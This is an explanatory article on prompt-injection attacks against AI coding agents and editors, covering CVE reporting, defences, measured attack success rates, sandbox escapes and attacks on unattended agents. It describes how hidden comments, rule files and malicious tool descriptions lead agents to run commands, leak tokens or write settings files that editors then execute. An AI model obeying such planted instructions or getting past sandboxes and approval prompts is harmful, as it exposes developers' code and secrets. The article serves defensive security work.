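Researchers who reported other weaknesses in coding agents got CVEs much less often. In *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the 2026 Black Hat Asia security conference, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman counted 26 reports of command injection, where an agent's safety check fails to recognise a forbidden command. Those reports led to seven CVEs, some reserved but not yet public. Across all the kinds of flaw in the talk, they had made at least 81 reports before they stopped counting, and had received 18 CVEs.

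That is a little over a fifth, compared with 24 CVEs for the 30-odd IDEsaster vulnerabilities The Hacker News reported. The totals aren't fully comparable, because the researchers tested different products for different flaws and may have counted repeated weaknesses differently. But the gap is too large to treat the number of CVEs as a measure of how many flaws exist.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that most of the large vendors fixed problems quickly but were slow to assign CVEs. Not every vendor agreed that using prompt injection to run code was a serious issue. The researchers warned that a coding agent with few CVEs probably has more than a few vulnerabilities. A company that relies on CVE alerts to decide when to update could therefore miss a fix such as Kiro's, for which AWS published only a bulletin.

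## Which defences work, and what 2026 showed

The attack needs text to mislead the model, a tool call to write a file, and an editor feature to respond to that file. Preventing any one of these steps stops the attack, but most available defences only make one of them less likely, so it makes sense to use several together.

### Keeping malicious text away from the agent

Marzouk advises developers to use agents only with projects and files they trust. This requires no new software and keeps a stranger's README or rule file away from the agent. But it also rules out using an agent to explain unfamiliar code, which is one of its most useful jobs. A trusted project can also become dangerous if an attacker submits a malicious code change or takes over a contributor's account, as Zhu, Zhao and colleagues note in *Beyond the Payload* (2026).

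The editor's trust prompt does little to enforce the advice. In October 2026, Gal Weizman's company, Forever Security, reported flaws in the browsers built into five AI tools. Weizman said that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" because an AI tool is unusable otherwise (Zorz, 2026, *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*). Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents (KIberblick, 2026, *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*), so it has an interest in the matter. But Copilot Chat does depend on folder trust, which supports his point.

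Another defence is to remove hidden text before the agent reads it. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub for text that the site hides from human readers but agents still receive. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents. When they replayed these attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them and the other four carried out none. Removing HTML comments, which GitHub never displays, stopped all of the attacks.

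This filter takes few resources, but it doesn't catch instructions in visible text, which the researchers didn't look for. It would also disrupt legitimate work, because about two thirds of the 2,281 hidden messages they found came from projects that use them to coordinate their own agents.

Developers can also add security rules to the agent's standing instructions. Zhu and colleagues tested this as part of 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex on projects in which they had planted malicious code. The rules made the agent warn the user more often but didn't clearly reduce the number of successful attacks. Many of the warnings came after the code had run.

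### How often injection still works

Marzouk's advice to vendors assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, and in 2025 that assumption was easy to defend. That September, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) published *Your AI, My Shell*, the first large set of measurements for AI coding editors. They wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They put each one in a rule file, then asked Cursor or GitHub Copilot to reorganise a project's code according to the rules.

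When Cursor chose the model automatically, it ran malicious commands in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. The researchers also compared specific models on one of the five projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded about 75% of the time in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot. Both models were safer in Copilot, which suggests that the editor also affects how often attacks succeed.

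The researchers had turned on auto-approval for all commands, so their figures measure how often an agent would carry out an attack with nobody checking. A user who read each command could have stopped some of the attacks. Rule files also favour the attacker because agents are supposed to obey them. But the researchers disguised their instructions only lightly, removing openly hostile wording and presenting the commands as debugging steps. A real attacker might hide them more thoroughly.

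In March 2026, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* compared how seven tools had performed in its November 2025 tests. Each tool faced four attacks from a malicious MCP server, which hid instructions in its tool descriptions. "Partial" means the attack ran with some warning or limitation.

| Tool | Reading sensitive files | Logging the user's activity | Creating a phishing link | Running a remote script |
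|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The researchers judged Claude Desktop and Cline the most secure. Cline's ranking is debatable, because Cline ran a remote script, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Continue didn't fail any test outright. Cline did have the clearest warnings and the best logs. Some of the "safe" results are weak evidence about a tool's design. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the phishing test because a terminal tool couldn't produce the link, and in several other tests the model itself refused. Cursor ran on its default mix of models, which may account for part of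 its poor result. None of the attacks involved writing a settings file, so the comparison doesn't cover what an editor does after such a file is written.

Newer models are much harder to mislead. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, reports that attackers failed in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), citing another Anthropic system card, reports that adaptive attacks in a coding test succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

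A model that resists every attack in one test may still be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt-injection attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

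Anthropic ran or commissioned most of these tests on its own models. Outside researchers have reported higher rates, but for older models. In *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026), standard injections succeeded 23.3% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude Code was less useful under attack, with a utility score of 36.7% compared with 70.0% for Codex.

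Marzouk's premise therefore still holds, although it matters less for someone using the best models than it did in 2025. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who reaches many people. If an injection worked in one in 1,000 sessions, an attacker who reached 1,000 independent sessions would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000).

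Switching to a newer model is one of the easiest defences, but the best models usually cost more. A team that uses a small, cheap model to sort bug reports gives up some of this protection. When Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks, the attacks succeeded only against one small, fast model.

Resistance to injection also doesn't protect an agent that runs malicious code as part of its job. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the planted code stole data in 45.5% of runs when the user asked Codex to run the project's tests, but in only 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. Running the tests meant running the attacker's code, so the agent didn't have to follow any hidden instruction.

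### Restricting the agent's tools

Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs for its task. For a coding agent, it may mean blocking access to files that contain passwords, limiting searches to the workspace, or turning off the terminal. An agent can't leak a secret it can't read, or use a settings file to start a program if it can't write to that file.

The host program has to enforce these limits, because a misled model may ignore them. They also have to cover different routes to the same result. To test whether turning off the terminal would have stopped their attacks, Liu, Zhao and colleagues told the agent to put the malicious commands in the project's source code instead. It did so in 277 of 314 tests. The commands would then run without a request for approval when the developer ran the program. Narrow permissions also make the agent less useful, since it can't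 run tests to check its work without a terminal.

Requiring human approval for writes to settings files is a more targeted measure. Agents rarely have a good reason to change these files, so users should see few extra prompts and have reason to be suspicious of any they do see. This requirement would have stopped the settings-file attacks on Copilot and Cursor if the user had refused the change. But it protects only the files on the vendor's list, as Cursor discovered with the workspace file. It also doesn't prevent the schema leak, which works with any JSON file.

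Approval also depends on an accurate prompt. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, reported that six AI coding tools could show users a misleading approval prompt or act before the user approved. AWS, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not announced a fix when Wiz published it.

Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Wiz replied that people can't meaningfully consent to an edit if the prompt hides what it will change. This seems right, because although trusting a folder may be the user's responsibility, only the vendor can make the prompt accurate. Anthropic later told Wiz that Claude Code had gained a relevant warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected.

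Wiz recommends that tools show the real destination of each write and never save a change before the user approves it. But people get tired of approving changes. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* describes users who approve a long series of edits at once, which lets a malicious one through. Users have less reason to do this when a vendor requires approval only for the few dangerous files.

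### Restricting the editor

The editor is the last place to stop the attack, and a defence there works even if the model follows the injected instructions. One such defence is to restrict where the editor can send requests. Microsoft's security team recommends fixed technical blocks on outgoing data, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* A list of approved addresses would stop a leak to an attacker's own server, but not a leak through an approved site where the attacker could receive data. Such lists also need maintenance, and a strict one can break useful features, such as the schema downloads that Cursor's users lost.

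A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, so it can contain a malicious command that the agent runs directly. But the sandbox often covers only the agent, while Marzouk's attacks rely on the editor outside it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported that trusted programs outside the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity acted on files the agent had written. This repeats Marzouk's main finding in products that had added a sandbox.

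Running the editor, its helper programs and the agent together inside a container or virtual machine is safer because it isolates them from the rest of the computer. An attacker may still get everything inside, including the source code and any access keys the developer has put there. The developer also has to set up the environment and decide which keys it needs.

Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording whether the user, the project or the agent created each file. The editor could then refuse to run a program named in a file the agent wrote, while still using the developer's own settings. This would address the cause more directly than a list of protected files. But the editor would have to keep these records accurate as files are copied and edited, and a malicious settings file that came with the project would need a separate rule.

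### What "Secure for AI" adds

Marzouk also makes a broader recommendation, which he calls "Secure for AI". He wants software makers to consider how someone could abuse a product's AI components over time, including through features that existed before the AI. This would add to two existing principles, secure by design, which means building security into a product from the start, and secure by default, which means shipping it with safe settings.

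This principle may not be new. Secure-by-design practice already includes reassessing risks when a product changes, and adding an agent that can write files is a large change. In that sense, IDEsaster shows that vendors failed to follow existing advice.

The new name, "Secure for AI", is still useful because the failure is easy to repeat. A vendor can add an agent without changing the code that loads settings files, so a review of the new code may not cover that older feature. Under "Secure for AI", adding an agent is itself a reason to review the older feature. The same would apply to a company that builds on another company's editor and has never read most of its code.

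But the principle doesn't specify how to do the review, and a vendor could say it follows "Secure for AI" without changing anything. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking vendors questions whose answers are easier to check, including which files the agent can write, which programs outside the sandbox trust those files, and which commands skip approval. For a product based on VS Code, honest answers would have included the settings, task and workspace files. This would take considerable work, since editors have many features and users install extensions that add more.

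### Whether the problem persisted

AWS disclosed several related flaws in the first half of 2026. They all involve a malicious project, but only some need an agent.

| CVE | Product | What has to happen | Agent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-4295 | Kiro before 0.8.0 | The user opens a malicious project | No |
| 2026-12957 | Amazon Q Developer | The user opens a malicious project and trusts it | No |
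| 2026-12958 | Amazon Q Developer | The agent writes to a file outside the workspace | Yes, in Wiz's test |
| 2026-10591 | Kiro | The agent writes a task file, and the user opens the folder | Yes |

The first flaw became public on 17 March. According to AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026), opening a malicious project was enough for an attacker to run code. AWS told users who couldn't update to avoid untrusted projects. On 23 June, AWS published *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). CVE-2026-12957 could let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically, and AWS offered no workaround, only an update.

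Neither CVE-2026-4295 nor CVE-2026-12957 required prompt injection, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented them. They belong to an older group of flaws in which a program trusts the contents of a folder too much. Codex CLI had a similar flaw, which The Hacker News reported alongside IDEsaster. At startup, it ran commands from a project's configuration without the user's approval.

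These flaws are therefore poor evidence that Marzouk's attack class persisted. The Kiro task-file flaw is much better evidence, because exploiting it required both the agent and an old editor feature. AWS disclosed it about six months after Marzouk's post and eight months after its own bulletin on Kiro's settings files. That flaw and the findings of Cohen and colleagues show that vendors were still finding and fixing the same kind of problem well into 2026.

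Google lowered the severity rating of the two Antigravity flaws that Cohen and colleagues reported because it considered them hard to exploit, and it did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The attacks depended on a developer trusting a malicious project, a condition similar to those AWS and Microsoft had cited in 2025.

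### Agents that run with little supervision

Teams that let agents work alone lose the protection of human approval, and the high rates in *Your AI, My Shell* come from this kind of setup. Warnings are also less useful if nobody is there to read them. A team might easily leave an unattended agent to run a project's tests, which was the riskiest task in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

Real attackers already seem interested in these agents. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks, more than half of which targeted agents that sort bug reports, review code or run automated checks for a project's maintainers. In July 2026, an attacker tried to make an agent working for Google's Gemini CLI project expose an access token. About one attack in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had probably studied the project first. Attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million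 items, but the search covered only hidden text.

A malicious settings file may do nothing on a server where no editor is open. But an agent running there can save the file to the shared project, and a developer who later downloads the project may open it in an editor that acts on the file. Teams can reduce this risk by requiring a person to review any change to settings, task or workspace files before it enters the shared project. Such changes are uncommon, so reviewing them takes much less work than approving every action the agent takes.

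The other limits have to work without a person. A team can run each job in a temporary environment, restrict its network access, and give it an access token that expires quickly and covers only that job. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports needs permission to add labels but not to change code. With these limits, a successful injection could still mislabel a report, but it could steal or damage little else.

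Teams also need to protect the messages that agents use to coordinate. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone allowed to comment could write a similar marker, and an agent that relied on it might treat a stranger's comment as permission to proceed. Teams should therefore store approvals where only authorised accounts can write them.
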